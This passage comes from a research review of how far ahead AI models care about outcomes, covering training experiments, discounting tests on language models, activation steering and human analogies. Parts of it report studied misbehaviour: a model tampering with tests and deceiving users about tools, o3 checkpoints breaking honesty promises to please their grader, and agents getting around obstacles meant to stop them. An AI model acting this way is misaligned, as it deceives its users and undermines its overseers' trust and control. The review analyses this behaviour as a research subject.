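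In the first results, misalignment rose sharply as soon as the model trained on risky advice. In the next phase, 40 safe examples were enough to bring it down again. The model then stayed aligned through another phase of training on risky advice, so the safe training seemed to have made it resistant.

The researchers then noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When they rewrote the answers to similar lengths and repeated the experiment, the realigned model became misaligned again in the second risky phase. In their abstract, they also report that the rapid realignment largely disappeared, but their account of the results mentions only the loss of resistance to misalignment. In either case, the difference in answer length had produced what looked like a lasting change in the model's values.

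They also looked for the internal transition by comparing, at each point in training, the direction in which the adapter's parameters had just moved with the direction of their next movement. A sharp turn appeared at about step 200 of the first risky phase, but it did not match the rise in misaligned answers and did not recur in later phases. Instead, the parameters moved back and forth in every phase, whether the model was becoming more or less aligned.

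In the retest, Rao and colleagues could still produce sudden misalignment with risky data, and they saw similar trends with bad medical advice. But they used only one base model, and they report the results with matched answer lengths only briefly. They also started from a finished chat model, which had probably learned from its training text how a reckless adviser talks. Bringing out an existing way of talking may take far fewer updates than forming a new objective. A reported jump in a model's time horizon would need the same checks: matched data, more than one model and an internal measure that rises when the behaviour does.

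### Planning and motives across checkpoints

A few studies have tracked planning, or something like a motive, through reinforcement learning. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), researchers saved 50 checkpoints over the first fifth of an agent's training. At each one, they trained simple detectors to find two concepts that the agent uses for planning. The concepts largely emerged early and then improved slightly over the rest of that period. Research on objective horizons lacks this kind of record, and this study covers only planning.

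Dishonesty is closer to a motive, though it can still serve a very short-term goal, such as passing the current test. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) tracked how often versions of OpenAI's o3-mini deceived users about tools during training on programming problems. One version was trained with a flawed scoring program that did not detect when the model tampered with the tests, and by the end it cheated about 80 per cent of the time. Its deception about tools rose during training, while that of a model trained without the flaw fell. The reward clearly affected a behaviour that it did not directly target.

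The most direct attempt to follow a motive through training comes from OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) examined checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. They wanted to know whether the model was increasingly doing what it thought would earn reward from its grader, the automated process that scores answers in training.

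A model whose objective is to please its grader usually behaves just like one whose objective is to help its users. To tell them apart, the researchers made two copies of each checkpoint and trained them on thousands of invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards a certain habit while the company's leadership prefers the opposite, and in the other's, these preferences are reversed. Any difference in the copies' behavior would show whose preferences the model followed. The researchers first confirmed that the method worked on models they had trained to please a known party.

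In one test, the model had promised to be honest but could finish a coding task only by breaking its promise. An early checkpoint broke it 40 per cent of the time after reading documents saying that the grader rewards finishing the task, and 24 per cent after reading that it rewards honesty. For a late checkpoint, the figures were 87 and 9 per cent. Believing that the grader rewards finishing the task rather than honesty roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise at the early checkpoint and multiplied them by almost 70 at the late one. Across 14 coding tests that used harmless style choices, the tendency to side with the grader also trended upwards. When the documents described a conflict between two other parties, such as users and the company's leadership, the results changed little.

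So a motive-like trait can grow substantially during a real training run without anyone intending it. These results don't show whether it grew suddenly or gradually. The honesty test compared an early checkpoint with a late one, and the whole change could have happened in a short stretch between them. The upward trend on the coding tests looks more gradual, but it is an average over many tests and three habits, which could hide sudden changes in any one of them.

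The late checkpoint might also have been better at applying what it had read about the grader, without caring more about reward. The same difficulty arises in separating a model's concern for the future from its beliefs about what it can influence. Højmark and colleagues also note that their measure does not distinguish a model that wants approval for its own sake from one that seeks it to protect some other goal. A model that cares only about the current task could therefore score as highly as one that behaves well now to serve a goal years away.

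## Time preferences measured in language models

Economists measure how much people care about the future by offering them a choice between money now and more money later. Several research groups have given language models such choices. Their results are the closest anyone has come to measuring a large network's discount factor, although it is debatable what the answers reveal about a model's own objectives.

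### From choices to a discount curve

Suppose a tester offers a model $1,000 now or a larger sum in a year. The model takes the $1,000 when the later sum is $1,100, and waits when it is $3,000. The tester tries sums in between to find the indifference point, the amount at which the model is equally likely to choose either option. If that amount is $2,000, a dollar in a year is worth 50 cents now to the model. Repeating this with other delays gives a discount curve, which shows how much of its value a payment keeps after each delay.

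With a constant discount factor γ, the curve is exponential, and a payment loses the same fraction of its remaining value in every month of delay. People's choices usually fit a hyperbolic curve better:

V = A / (1 + kD)

Here A is the later sum, D is the delay, V is what the sum is worth now, and k is the discount rate. A higher k means less patience. If D is in days, k is a rate per day, and a payment delayed by 1/k days is worth half its full amount now.

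A hyperbolic chooser can change its mind as time passes. At a k of 0.013 per day, $80 in 60 days is worth about $45 today, so the chooser takes $50 today. If both payments come 60 days later, the $80 is worth about $31 and the $50 about $28, so the chooser prefers to wait for the $80. An exponential chooser never reverses its preference like this, because the extra delay multiplies both values by the same factor.

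The rough horizon used earlier, 1/(1−γ), is the sum of the exponential weights. Hyperbolic weights shrink so slowly that their sum grows without limit for every k, so a hyperbolic chooser has no horizon of this kind. The measure of its patience has to be k or the half-value delay, 1/k, instead.

### What changes in more capable models

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked models to choose between $1,000 now and 0.5 to 30 times that amount after 1 to 60 months. For each delay, they fitted a logistic function to the model's choices to find the indifference point. The resulting curve for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, was close to a hyperbola, and even the best-fitting exponential matched it poorly.

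Mazeika and colleagues then compared models of different ability, using scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. In more capable models, the hyperbolic discount curve fitted better and the exponential curve fitted worse. They conclude that larger models "place considerable weight on future value".

That conclusion goes further than the result, because the trend concerns the shape of the discount curve. The paper reports no trend in k, which sets how steeply a hyperbolic chooser discounts, and a perfectly hyperbolic chooser can be extremely impatient. With a k of 1 per month, such a chooser values a payment five years away at less than 2 per cent of its full amount, while an exponential chooser that discounts by 1 per cent a month values it at 55 per cent.

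A hyperbolic discount curve gives more weight to the distant future than an exponential curve that matches it at a shorter delay. If both curves keep 45 per cent of a payment's value after one year, the hyperbola keeps about 14 per cent after five years and the exponential about 2 per cent. Better hyperbolic fits are therefore evidence of how discounting changes with delay, but they don't show whether larger models are more patient overall.

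Mazeika and colleagues also excluded models whose answers did not form a consistent curve from their main analysis. A discounter of either kind should wait more often as the premium for waiting rises and less often as the delay grows, but *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) reports that most of the models it tested, including several that reason before answering, did not show this pattern. The two results may both be right, since *Sparks of Rationality* used different wording and much smaller sums, with later payments of roughly $25 to $85. In that case, the trend with ability describes only the models that discount consistently.

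### Two methods, opposite answers

In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) gave a standard psychological questionnaire to Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, openly available models with about 4 and 8 billion parameters. Each of its 27 questions offers a choice between a smaller sum today and a larger one days or months later. Kirby and colleagues had earlier used it to compare heroin users in treatment with people who did not use drugs.

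The paper's main text reports discount rates for the models that are 3 to 8 times lower than the human rate. One of the paper's examples confirms that these rates are per day. A model that switches from $47 today to $925 in 160 days has a discount rate k of (925/47 − 1)/160, or about 0.117. The formula gives the following values for a payment 180 days away.

| Chooser | k per day | Value kept after 180 days |
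|---|---|---|
| Heroin users in treatment | 0.025 | 18% |
| People who did not use drugs | 0.013 | 30% |
| Upper limit reported for the models | 0.005 | 53% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.0025 | 69% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.0016 | 78% |

The two Qwen models discount delayed rewards at about one-fifth and one-eighth of the human rate. When Qwen3-4B played a heroin user in treatment, its discount rate k rose to 0.0041, about a third of the human rate. The models were also role-playing in the ordinary condition, where the instructions told them that they were a 35-year-old adult with a stable job and average finances.

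Rios-Sialer and colleagues also tested the same models with a search that kept today's sum and the delay fixed and varied the later sum, up to 20 times today's, to find the exact dollar amount at which the model switched. With the ordinary persona, the median k was 0.018 for Qwen3-4B and 0.057 for Qwen3-8B when they answered directly, and 0.037 and 0.046 when they reasoned first. All four values are above the human value of 0.013, so the models seem less patient than people in the search, although they seem more patient on the questionnaire.

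Neither comparison is very reliable. People took only the questionnaire, so there is no human figure for the search. The search medians also cover only the questions on which a model switched. For Qwen3-8B answering directly, that was 8 of the 27 questions.

Some individual answers make little sense as time preferences. When Qwen3-4B reasoned before answering, it chose $31 today over $620 in a week, citing possible inflation. Qwen3-8B, playing the heroin user, chose $54 in 117 days over $54 immediately, and its answer described the delay as helping with impulse control.

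Rios-Sialer and colleagues had the models always give their most likely answer, and any chooser of that kind has to switch at some dollar amount, just as the coin agent switches at some γ. So the fact that a one-dollar difference can reverse a choice isn't by itself a sign of incoherence, though they also take it as one. The spread of the results is better evidence. A chooser with a single discount rate would give about the same k on every question, but for Qwen3-4B the median was 0.018, the mean 0.076 and the maximum 0.657.

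### Explicit deadlines

A separate test by Rios-Sialer and colleagues checked whether models respect a deadline. Each of 30 models answered 960 versions of a choice between $20,000 in six months and $100,000 to $500,000 in ten years. Most prompts told the model to pick whatever brought the greatest benefit within a stated time horizon. If that horizon is one, two or five years, the ten-year option pays out too late to count. The table shows how often four of the models chose the ten-year option.

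| Stated horizon | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 14% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 year | 55% | 47% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 years | 82% | 50% | 1% | 0% |
| 5 years | 92% | 53% | 3% | 0% |
| 10 years | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| None | 99% | 96% | 88% | 94% |

Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 is a later version of Qwen3-4B that always answers without reasoning first. Its results near 50 per cent reflect the order of the options rather than indecision. At these horizons it nearly always chose whichever option came first in the prompt, and swapping the order almost always reversed its answer.

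A model that ignores a two-year deadline has failed to apply an instruction, but this isn't evidence that it cares about the next ten years. Similarly, the frontier models that pass have shown only that they can follow the instruction. Rios-Sialer and colleagues suspect that the Claude models use a simple rule such as "under ten years, take the early money". But sound reasoning would give the same answers in this test, because the larger sum takes at least ten years to arrive. Their suspicion is more convincing for the smaller Claude models, whose answers began to depend on the order of the options at horizons of 20 and 50 years. The order barely affected Opus 4.7's answers.

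The choices without a deadline provide a check on the questionnaire. Under the hyperbolic formula, $100,000 in ten years is worth more than $20,000 in six months only if k is below about 0.0015 per day. Qwen3-4B's questionnaire result was 0.0025, so it should have taken the $20,000, but it chose the $100,000 about 97 per cent of the time. A rate fitted to delays of weeks or months may not apply to a delay of ten years, in which case it does not measure how far ahead the model's concern reaches.

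The two versions of Qwen3-4B also come closest to a before-and-after comparison in these studies. The older version's choices moved gradually towards the ten-year option as the deadline increased from six months to ten years. The newer version gives one response for deadlines up to six months, another for one to five years, and a third for ten years or more. Rios-Sialer and colleagues suggest that its specialised training replaced a graded response with something like a lookup table. They compared only the two finished models, so the change could have been sudden or gradual.

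### How a graded horizon becomes a choice

The same paper studies which internal parts of Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 connect time to choice. The model has 36 layers, each of which updates a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. In one experiment, two prompts were identical except that one included a sentence setting a time horizon of eight months. The model chose $20,000 in six months with that sentence and $500,000 in ten years without it.

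The researchers then copied activations from one run into the other, one layer at a time, and measured how much the choice shifted. Copying from the run with the deadline restored about a tenth of the deadline's effect at layer 20 and all of it by layer 24. Three other methods also pointed to the upper half of the network, between layers 17 and 35. The attention component in layer 24, which brings in information from other tokens, appeared most consistently.

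To see how these layers represent time, the researchers recorded activations on 4,588 prompts, most with a stated horizon between seconds and centuries. At the marker that ends the user's message, the activations were ordered from short horizons to long ones. However, activations that preceded a choice of the early option overlapped heavily with those that preceded a choice of the late one. Three tokens later, at the start of the model's reply, the two groups were cleanly separated. Over those few tokens, attention seemed to convert the graded horizon into a preference for one of the two options.

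This is a real example of the threshold effect described earlier, in which a choice flips even though the quantity behind it changes gradually. If the weight a model itself gives to the future affected its choices in the same way, its activations might reveal a gradual change during training that would appear as a sudden change in its choices.

But in most of this experiment, the prompt states the time horizon. A model has to represent "eight months" to follow an instruction about eight months, whatever its own preferences are. Its preference when the prompt sets no deadline would be more informative, but there is little evidence about it. In ten pairs of prompts without a deadline, the effect came mainly from attention in layers 21 and 22, and the other components that matter when there is a deadline contributed little.

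The researchers could also read from these layers, with about 95 per cent accuracy, whether a chain of arithmetic contained errors, so the layers are not dedicated to time. The researchers base their description of the orderly arrangement of horizons on plots and report no formal tests of how well the groups separate.

### Pushing the preference both ways

If a model's activations carry a time preference, changing them should change the model's choices. Mráz and Shenk (2026), in *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, tested this on Qwen3-32B, a larger model of the same family. They used 400 questions, each with a short-term and a long-term answer. For a prompt about developing a roadmap, for example, one answer covered what the team could deliver in 30 days and the other covered the position it wanted in ten years. They averaged the model's activations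 over each kind of answer and subtracted the short-term average from the long-term one, which gave a direction, d, in activation space.

While the model answered new questions, they added a multiple of this direction at one layer:

h(new) = h(old) + α · d

Here h is the list of activations, d has length 1, and α sets the strength. A positive α pushes towards long-term answers and a negative α towards short-term ones.

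They tested the effect on choices about money, which they had not used to find the direction. In each case, a user is offered one sum now or another later and asks which to choose. The later sum was between 1 and 100 times the earlier one, and the delay ranged from an hour to ten years. The table gives the results at layer 40, with the indifference points averaged over all the delays.

| Push | Later sum needed to match the sum now | Share of answers that favour waiting |
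|---|---|---|
| Towards the short term (α = −128) | 8.34 times | 36% |
| None | 2.67 times | 55% |
| Towards the long term (α = +128) | 1.12 times | 80% |

The effect was largest at long delays. The sum needed for the model to recommend waiting ten years was over 56 times as large under the short-term push as under the long-term one. The true gap is probably wider, because under the short-term push the model always recommended taking the money now, even when the later sum was 100 times larger. Under the long-term push, a later sum less than 1.8 times the immediate one must have been enough, which corresponds to a return of at most about 6 per cent a year. Waiting for that return is ordinary financial advice, so the long-term push did not make the model unusually far-sighted.

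Pushes of the same size in random directions had much less effect. Across layers, the chosen direction made the average indifference point 4.6 to 14.5 times higher under the short-term push than under the long-term one. For random directions, the ratio ranged from 0.39 to 1.69, so they did not consistently raise or lower the indifference point. The strongest pushes were large, though always less than 70 per cent of the activations' usual length, and may also have altered other things.

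The transfer from business planning to money suggests that the two subjects share some internal quantity, which bears on whether a network has anything like a discount factor or only separate tendencies for separate subjects. Mráz and Shenk warn that this quantity may not be time alone, since long-term answers also tend to be more abstract and less urgent. They don't report whether asking the model to think long-term would work as well.

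A moderate push towards the long term also made the model's travel itineraries more sensible. Pushes towards the short term made them worse, as did a very strong push towards the long term. An intervention that appears to change what a model values may therefore partly change how well it plans.

The preference moves both ways, so the model can already give short-sighted and far-sighted answers, and its usual answers lie in between. Training would not have to create a new mechanism to shift the preference. Intermediate states also exist. When Rios-Sialer and colleagues steered the smaller Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 in a similar way, its average preference for long-term answers rose steadily with steering strength. At layer 22, their preference score was 0.17 with no steering, 0.68 at a strength of 20, 0.93 at 30, 1.17 at 40 and 1.39 at 50.

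Training could probably produce a similar effect through small parameter changes, so these results fit gradual drift well. They are also compatible with a quick change, because training could make such small changes in few updates if the data strongly favoured them. Wheaton doubts that training would reward this shift, and neither experiment shows that it would.

### What answers about money reveal

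In these experiments the model mostly acts as an adviser or plays a character. It can't spend the money itself, so nothing it pursues depends on the choice. A model that cared only about its current answer could still give good advice about pensions, because training rewards good advice, and a model with a goal decades away could still tell a user to take the money now.

*Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025) reproduces an exchange in which a model chose between 20 cents in four weeks and an alternative that fell step by step from 20 cents to 13. Asked how it had reached its answer, the model replied that it had no use for money and no preference of its own, and that it had estimated where a typical person would switch, based on economic research on hyperbolic discounting.

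Such an explanation may be wrong. In one of the tests by Rios-Sialer and colleagues, Qwen3-4B argued for taking $14 today and then gave "later" as its final answer. But if models do copy human patterns, this could also explain why more capable models fit a hyperbola better in *Utility Engineering*, since they know more about how people choose. Mazeika and colleagues reject the idea that models merely repeat their training data, noting that preferences over hundreds of outcomes become more consistent in larger models and that simple detectors can predict them from the activations. This is good evidence that the answers have an organised source inside the model, but that source could be a detailed picture of what people want.

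The answers also depend heavily on how the question is presented. With no deadline, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the ten-year investment 94 per cent of the time when it came second in the prompt, and 17 per cent when it came first. Its average of 55 per cent therefore mostly reflects the order of the options, not a moderate preference. For some models, changing whether the decision was described as, for example, a committee's or an individual's moved the result by more than 20 percentage points. If such an average rose between two checkpoints of one model, the model might only have become more sensitive to order.

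All three main studies examine finished models. Mazeika and colleagues compare models of different ability, but these models also differ in size, data and training method, so the trend across them can't replace measurements of one model throughout training. The methods allow researchers to repeat the measurements on checkpoints.

### Persistence on long tasks

Developers now train some models to work for long periods without supervision. How such a model behaves over a long task is more relevant to its objectives than its advice about hypothetical payments. OpenAI's post *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes limited internal use of one such model, which failed in new ways that the company's existing pre-release tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, added monitoring that follows a whole sequence of actions, and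 then restored limited access.

OpenAI explains that persistence lets such models solve difficult, open-ended problems but also gives them more opportunities to take unwanted actions. In a hypothetical example where each step has an independent 0.1 per cent chance of an unwanted action, a 10-step task has about a 1 per cent chance of including at least one, and a 2,000-step task has about an 86 per cent chance. A developer that moved from short tasks to long ones would therefore see far more incidents, even if the model's objective stayed the same.

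A model could also persist only because training rewarded persistence. If it earns reward for finishing a three-day task, its incentivized episode lasts at least three days, so trying again on the third day after two days of failure brings reward within the episode. Getting around an obstacle that was supposed to stop the model may also bring reward within the episode, and this can be dangerous even if it serves no goal beyond the task. Suppose the coin agent's episodes last ten hours and it breaks through a wall in the ninth hour to reach more coins. Its developers have learned that it is capable and that walls do not deter it, but they still don't know whether it cares about what happens after the episode ends.

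A sacrifice by the agent, such as leaving coins unclaimed in the tenth hour to have more in the eleventh, would be better evidence. The earlier cautions about what the agent believes and what its training rewarded would still apply.

As Carlsmith suggests, longer training tasks might still make a model more likely to form a goal that extends beyond the task. OpenAI's earlier tests missed failures that occurred over long stretches of work. A questionnaire that a model answers with a single word is much shorter than most tests, so it might also miss such a goal.

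## Sudden changes in how far ahead people care

Psychologists have measured the same people's patience repeatedly over months and years, but nobody has tracked a model's objectives this way during training. The dispute over Wheaton's argument has also included human examples from the start. Scher suggested that a model's time horizon might jump, and compared this to people who do not care about outcomes 100 or 1,000 years away until someone persuades them of longtermism, and then "suddenly care about 10,000 years out".

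Scher made the comparison in one sentence and gave no specific case. It is appealing because someone who becomes a longtermist keeps their memories, skills and most of their habits. The main change seems to be how far ahead they care about outcomes, and a few days of reading may be enough to cause it. The comparison is useful only if people acquire values in roughly the way networks do, and if these conversions are as sudden as they look.

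### The objection from evolution

Another commenter objected to Wheaton's reasoning by pointing to effective altruists, who try to do as much good as possible with their money and careers. They sometimes have goals that extend billions of years into the future, yet evolution shaped people only through near-term results, such as what happened to their genes over the next one to three generations. If a process that responds to near-term results could not produce long-term goals, effective altruists would not have such goals.

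DavidW replied that the effects of genes continue indefinitely, so evolution is more like training that rewards a model for its long-term effects. He has never denied that such training could produce long-term goals. He also thought evolution was a poor analogy for gradient descent, which resembles one climber taking small steps uphill. He pictured evolution as many points scattered over the hill, each producing new points that differ from it at random and dying at a rate that depends on its position. A new point can land on the far side of a dip, so improvements don't have to be local. Human culture evolves at the same time, which complicates things further.

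A rough calculation supports his claim about delayed effects. Suppose a gene reduces its carriers' surviving offspring by a tenth in each of ten generations, then triples them in the eleventh. After ten generations the carriers are about 35 per cent as numerous as they would have been without the gene, and after the eleventh they are about 5 per cent more numerous. Evolution can therefore favour a benefit that arrives centuries later, if the gene survives until then. Gradient descent cannot favour such a delayed benefit in a coin agent whose training measures nothing after the tenth minute.

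But this doesn't explain longtermists. Natural selection favours genes that benefit their carriers' own descendants, whereas longtermists want to help strangers, most of whom would be no more closely related to them than anyone else. So a narrower version of the commenter's objection still holds, namely that evolution produced some people with a concern it never selected for.

An argument about ice cream suggests how that could happen. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, cites people's desire for ice cream as a preference that evolution did not aim at. Quintin Pope answers, in *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”*, that our ancestors had no ice cream, so evolution could not penalise the desire for it. Developers, by contrast, can penalise a model for unwanted behaviour. Our ancestors also had few occasions to give up food to help people 10,000 years later, so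 evolution had little chance to penalise a willingness to do so.

Wheaton's local-slope argument is weakest when training rarely makes a system choose between reward now and gains later. Longtermists are evidence that concern for the distant future can arise without being rewarded, but not that a few updates can produce it, because evolution took a very long time to build the minds that later adopted it.

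### Whether people acquire values as networks do

DavidW told Scher that human value learning is also a bad analogy for gradient descent. He argued that we know how gradient descent works because people wrote the code, but we don't know how people come to value things. He could not identify the training goal or the reward in the human case. Persuasive argument, personality and social proof (the tendency to follow what others do) often seem to play a part when people change their minds. People also decide their values to some extent, which he thought made sense for a social species that benefits from fitting in.

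He treated quick conversions as evidence for his side. Some people change their values soon after reading about effective altruism, and he could not see what would correspond to the reward signal there. He asked why gradient descent would make a model capable of such a radical shift. But he also pointed out that persuasion is generally difficult and that people often openly resist attempts to change their values.

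The commenter who raised evolution also asked about learning within a lifetime. The brain presumably adjusts its synapses, the connections between nerve cells, by a process a little like gradient descent. Wheaton expects a model to adopt the intended goal if it understands that goal early enough. By the same reasoning, children who learned early about the brain's reward circuitry should grow up to live for reward. The commenter acknowledged that some people do live mainly for their own happiness, but most do not. DavidW took this mismatch as a sign that gradient descent is a poor model of human learning.

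Pope holds nearly the opposite view about learning within a lifetime. In the same essay, he writes that human value formation is not very complex and does not rely on principles very different from those behind deep learning. He agrees with DavidW that evolution is a poor comparison, since it shaped human learning only indirectly, through the genome, while developers train the whole network directly. If Pope is right about learning, human cases become more relevant to both sides, including the many people whose values stay stable as well as the few who convert.

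Carlsmith compares brains to networks and reaches a conclusion closer to Wheaton's. In his example, no tiny change to a family man's synapses would turn him into a longtermist. If we can learn nothing about gradient descent from brains, this example supports Wheaton no more than Scher's supports Wheaton's opponents.

The two examples are compatible, and could even describe the same man. A book might make him a longtermist in a week even though no tiny adjustment to his synapses could, because he can already reason from the premises it gives him to the conclusion. This doesn't depend on finding a direction in which each small change makes him slightly more of a longtermist. Carlsmith's claim has an exception if the man is already close to being persuaded. A very small change might then persuade him, just as a small rise in γ makes the coin agent start waiting when it is near the threshold.

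Alternatively, the man's concern may never have been limited to the near future. Carlsmith mentions people who discount the future only insofar as it is uncertain or beyond their influence. Suppose the man is one of them, and has ignored the distant future because he thought nobody could affect it. An argument that people alive now can prevent human extinction might change his behaviour completely. It would do so by changing how much influence he believes he has, while his objective horizon, which covers outcomes he knows he can influence, would have been long all along.

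Other people already accept that they can affect the distant future, and come to believe that their concern for strangers today commits them to caring equally about strangers later. This resembles the systematisation that Ngo describes in models. Carlsmith's caution about treating reflective people as a guide to AI systems applies here too. Longtermists are a small group who get noticed because their conclusion is unusual, while people who read the same arguments and carry on as before go unnoticed.

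### How stable patience is

DavidW suggested that the discussion would benefit from an expert in how human values form. Psychologists have measured delay discounting, the tendency to value a reward less the later it comes, much more carefully than how far into the future people's moral concern reaches. Results on delay discounting show how a related trait normally changes.

Kris Kirby tested the stability of discount rates in *One-year temporal stability of delay-discount rates* (2009). He gave 100 students a money questionnaire much like the one the Qwen models later answered. Of these, 81 came back after five weeks and 46 after 57 weeks. Students' discount rates had a correlation of 0.77 over the first five weeks, 0.71 over roughly the next year, and 0.63 over the full 57 weeks. Kirby compared these figures to the stability of personality traits.

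Much of the instability probably comes from imprecise measurement, since the correlation is only 0.77 even over five weeks. If we assume that nobody really changed in those five weeks, the correlation between students' underlying rates over the longer period is about 0.63/0.77, or 0.82. This correction is rough, partly because fewer than half the students came back for the last session.

A high correlation means that the more patient students tended to stay more patient than the others, but it does not show that nobody changed suddenly. If 1 per cent of people changed suddenly each year, there would be a 63 per cent chance of finding no such change among 46 people in one year. Studies of this size can show that sudden changes are not the norm, but they provide little evidence about how often such changes happen.

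People become more patient as they grow up. In *Age differences in future orientation and delay discounting* (2009), Laurence Steinberg and colleagues tested 935 people aged 10 to 30. They offered each person a hypothetical $1,000 after delays from a day to a year, and found the smaller immediate sum that the person valued equally. Younger adolescents settled for smaller immediate sums than people aged 16 and over. However, how much participants said they planned ahead kept increasing with age into young adulthood. This is some evidence that, in humans, concern for later rewards and the habit of planning can develop on different schedules.

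Steinberg and colleagues tested different people at each age, so their results could not show how any one person changed. Michelle Achterberg and colleagues (2016) tested 192 people aged 8 to 26 twice, two years apart, and found the greatest patience in late adolescence. The evidence supports gradual change in the average adolescent, but two tests per person can't distinguish a steady two-year change from one that happened in a month.

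Patience can also shift within minutes. Jan Peters and Christian Büchel (2010) asked people to choose between €20 immediately and more money later. On some trials, they reminded people of something they had planned for around the later payment date, such as a holiday. People chose the later payment more often when they saw a reminder. In *Promoting farsighted decisions via episodic future thinking* (2022), Sarah Rösch and colleagues combined 174 results from 48 articles on imagining one's own future. The average effect was 0.44 standard deviations. If patience follows a bell curve, the average person who has just imagined the future is more patient than about 67 per cent of people who have not.

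That is a moderate shift. It was larger when the imagined events were positive, vivid and related to the choice. Peters and Büchel ran trials with and without reminders in the same session, so the reminders probably changed what people had in mind when they chose rather than permanently changing what they cared about. The closest equivalent in a language model is an extra sentence in the prompt.

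None of these studies measured anything like the change Scher described. At the discount rate typical of people who did not use drugs, 0.013 per day, a million dollars in 10,000 years is worth about $21 today. But longtermists do not expect to receive that money, and there is no reason why they should discount their own income less than other people do. Someone could take $50 today over $80 in two months and still give a tenth of their salary to prevent a disaster in a later century. If people's patience about their own income differs in this way from their concern for the distant future, a single discount factor describes them poorly, and the same may be true of networks.

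### Reports of sudden transformation

To study abrupt changes in values, the psychologists William Miller and Janet C'de Baca interviewed 55 people, recruited largely through a newspaper article, who said they had been transformed in a short time. In *Quantum Change* (2001), they describe such changes as vivid, surprising, benevolent and lasting. Some were sudden insights that followed from the person's earlier thinking, and others were mystical experiences that felt as if they came from outside.

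The interviewees also ranked a list of personal values, first as they remembered them from before the experience and then as they were at the time of the interview. Among the men, the top values were wealth, adventure and achievement before the change, and spirituality, personal peace and family afterwards. Wealth and pleasure fell far down the list. C'de Baca and Paula Wilbourne interviewed some of the group again about ten years later and found that the changes had generally lasted.

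These interviews are the best human evidence of a wholesale change of values within hours or days, but they are weak evidence of how it happened. The researchers sought out people who had changed suddenly, so they could not estimate how common such changes are, or how many other people had a similar experience and then went back to their old lives. Participants also ranked their earlier values from memory. The values that rose did not always concern a more distant future. For example, a man who stops pursuing wealth to spend more time with his family may well have shortened his horizon.

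In *Getting what you want by revising what you had* (1984), Michael Conway and Michael Ross showed how unreliable such memories can be. They randomly assigned students to a study-skills course or a waiting list, and had all of them rate their skills beforehand. The course did not improve grades, but students who had taken it later remembered their original ratings as lower than they were, which made it seem that they had improved. Students on the waiting list showed no such bias. Someone who believes an experience transformed them may similarly remember their earlier self as more short-sighted than it was, and may forget the weeks of doubt before the experience.

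Psychotherapy research avoids the problem of memory because patients fill in the same questionnaire at every session. In *Sudden gains and critical sessions in cognitive-behavioral therapy for depression* (1999), Tony Tang and Robert DeRubeis looked for large improvements between one session and the next among 61 patients. An improvement counted if the patient's depression score, on a scale from 0 to 63, fell by at least 7 points and by at least a quarter, and if scores in the sessions before the fall were clearly higher than those after it. About four in ten patients had such a gain, which averaged around 11 points and made up more than half of their total improvement.

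Tang and DeRubeis also found that patients changed their beliefs more in the session before a sudden gain than in comparison sessions, which suggests that a new way of seeing their problems led to the improvement. Among 107 people treated for social phobia, however, Stefan Hofmann and colleagues (2006) found that changes in thinking did not precede sudden gains, which occurred in only 22 of 967 intervals between sessions.

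Some apparent sudden gains may be gradual improvement combined with measurement error. Suppose a patient's true score falls by 1.5 points at every session, and random error with a standard deviation of 4 points affects each questionnaire. The recorded score will then drop by 7 points or more in about one interval out of six. The comparison of earlier and later sessions is meant to exclude such cases, but it can't exclude them all. As Cannon Thomas and Jacqueline Persons (2013) put it in the title of their paper, sudden gains can occur "even when the pattern of change is gradual". In addition, depression scores measure symptoms rather than values. A patient who recovers may start planning for next year again because they no longer feel hopeless about it, without having changed what they value.

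### Individual animals and the average curve

Animal experiments provide a more detailed record because researchers can observe every trial. Textbook learning curves rise quickly at first and then level off. In *The learning curve* (2004), Charles Gallistel, Stephen Fairhurst and Peter Balsam argued that this shape comes from averaging over a group. They reanalysed records from standard tasks in which pigeons learned to peck at a light that signalled food, rabbits learned to blink before a puff of air, and rats and mice learned to navigate mazes. Most individual animals went abruptly from untrained to nearly fully trained performance, often in close to a single step.

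A group's average can hide sudden changes in its members. Suppose each of 100 pigeons switches from never pecking to always pecking on a single trial. If one switches on trial 51, another on trial 52 and so on up to trial 150, the group's average rises in a straight line over 100 trials. By trial 100, half of the pigeons have switched, so the average is 50% even though no pigeon pecks half the time. The smooth rise in patience during adolescence could hide sudden changes in individuals in the same way.

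An abrupt change in one animal's behaviour doesn't show that it learned abruptly. Gallistel and colleagues suggested that an animal might gather evidence about when food comes and start responding once it has enough. Alternatively, an association might grow steadily but affect behaviour only as its strength crosses a narrow range, in which case, they noted, observers would see almost none of its growth.

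Justin Harris (2011) found a more gradual pattern in rats that learned to approach a food tray. Each rat typically started responding after a delay, then responded more often over many trials. A model that combined a steadily growing association with a threshold fitted the individual records as well as the curves used by Gallistel and colleagues did. How sudden learning looks therefore depends partly on the task, and even records of single animals may not show whether the underlying change is gradual or abrupt.

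### Which changes in a model these cases resemble

A model's behaviour can change because training updates its parameters, because it reaches a new conclusion while reasoning, or because it receives new information. The table compares each human or animal case with the closest of these three causes.

| Case | What probably changes | Closest equivalent in a model |
|---|---|---|
| Growing patience in adolescence | The brain and its habits, over years | Many parameter updates, adding up to drift |
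| Imagining one's own future | What the person has in mind while choosing | New information in the prompt |
| Learning that one can affect the distant future | Believed influence | New information |
| Deciding that one's values extend to future people | The person's view of what they value | A conclusion reached by reasoning |
| Quantum change | Values, by the person's own account | A conclusion reached by reasoning, at least when it began with an insight |
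| Sudden gains in therapy | Symptoms, perhaps after a change in belief | A conclusion reached by reasoning, if the gain is real |
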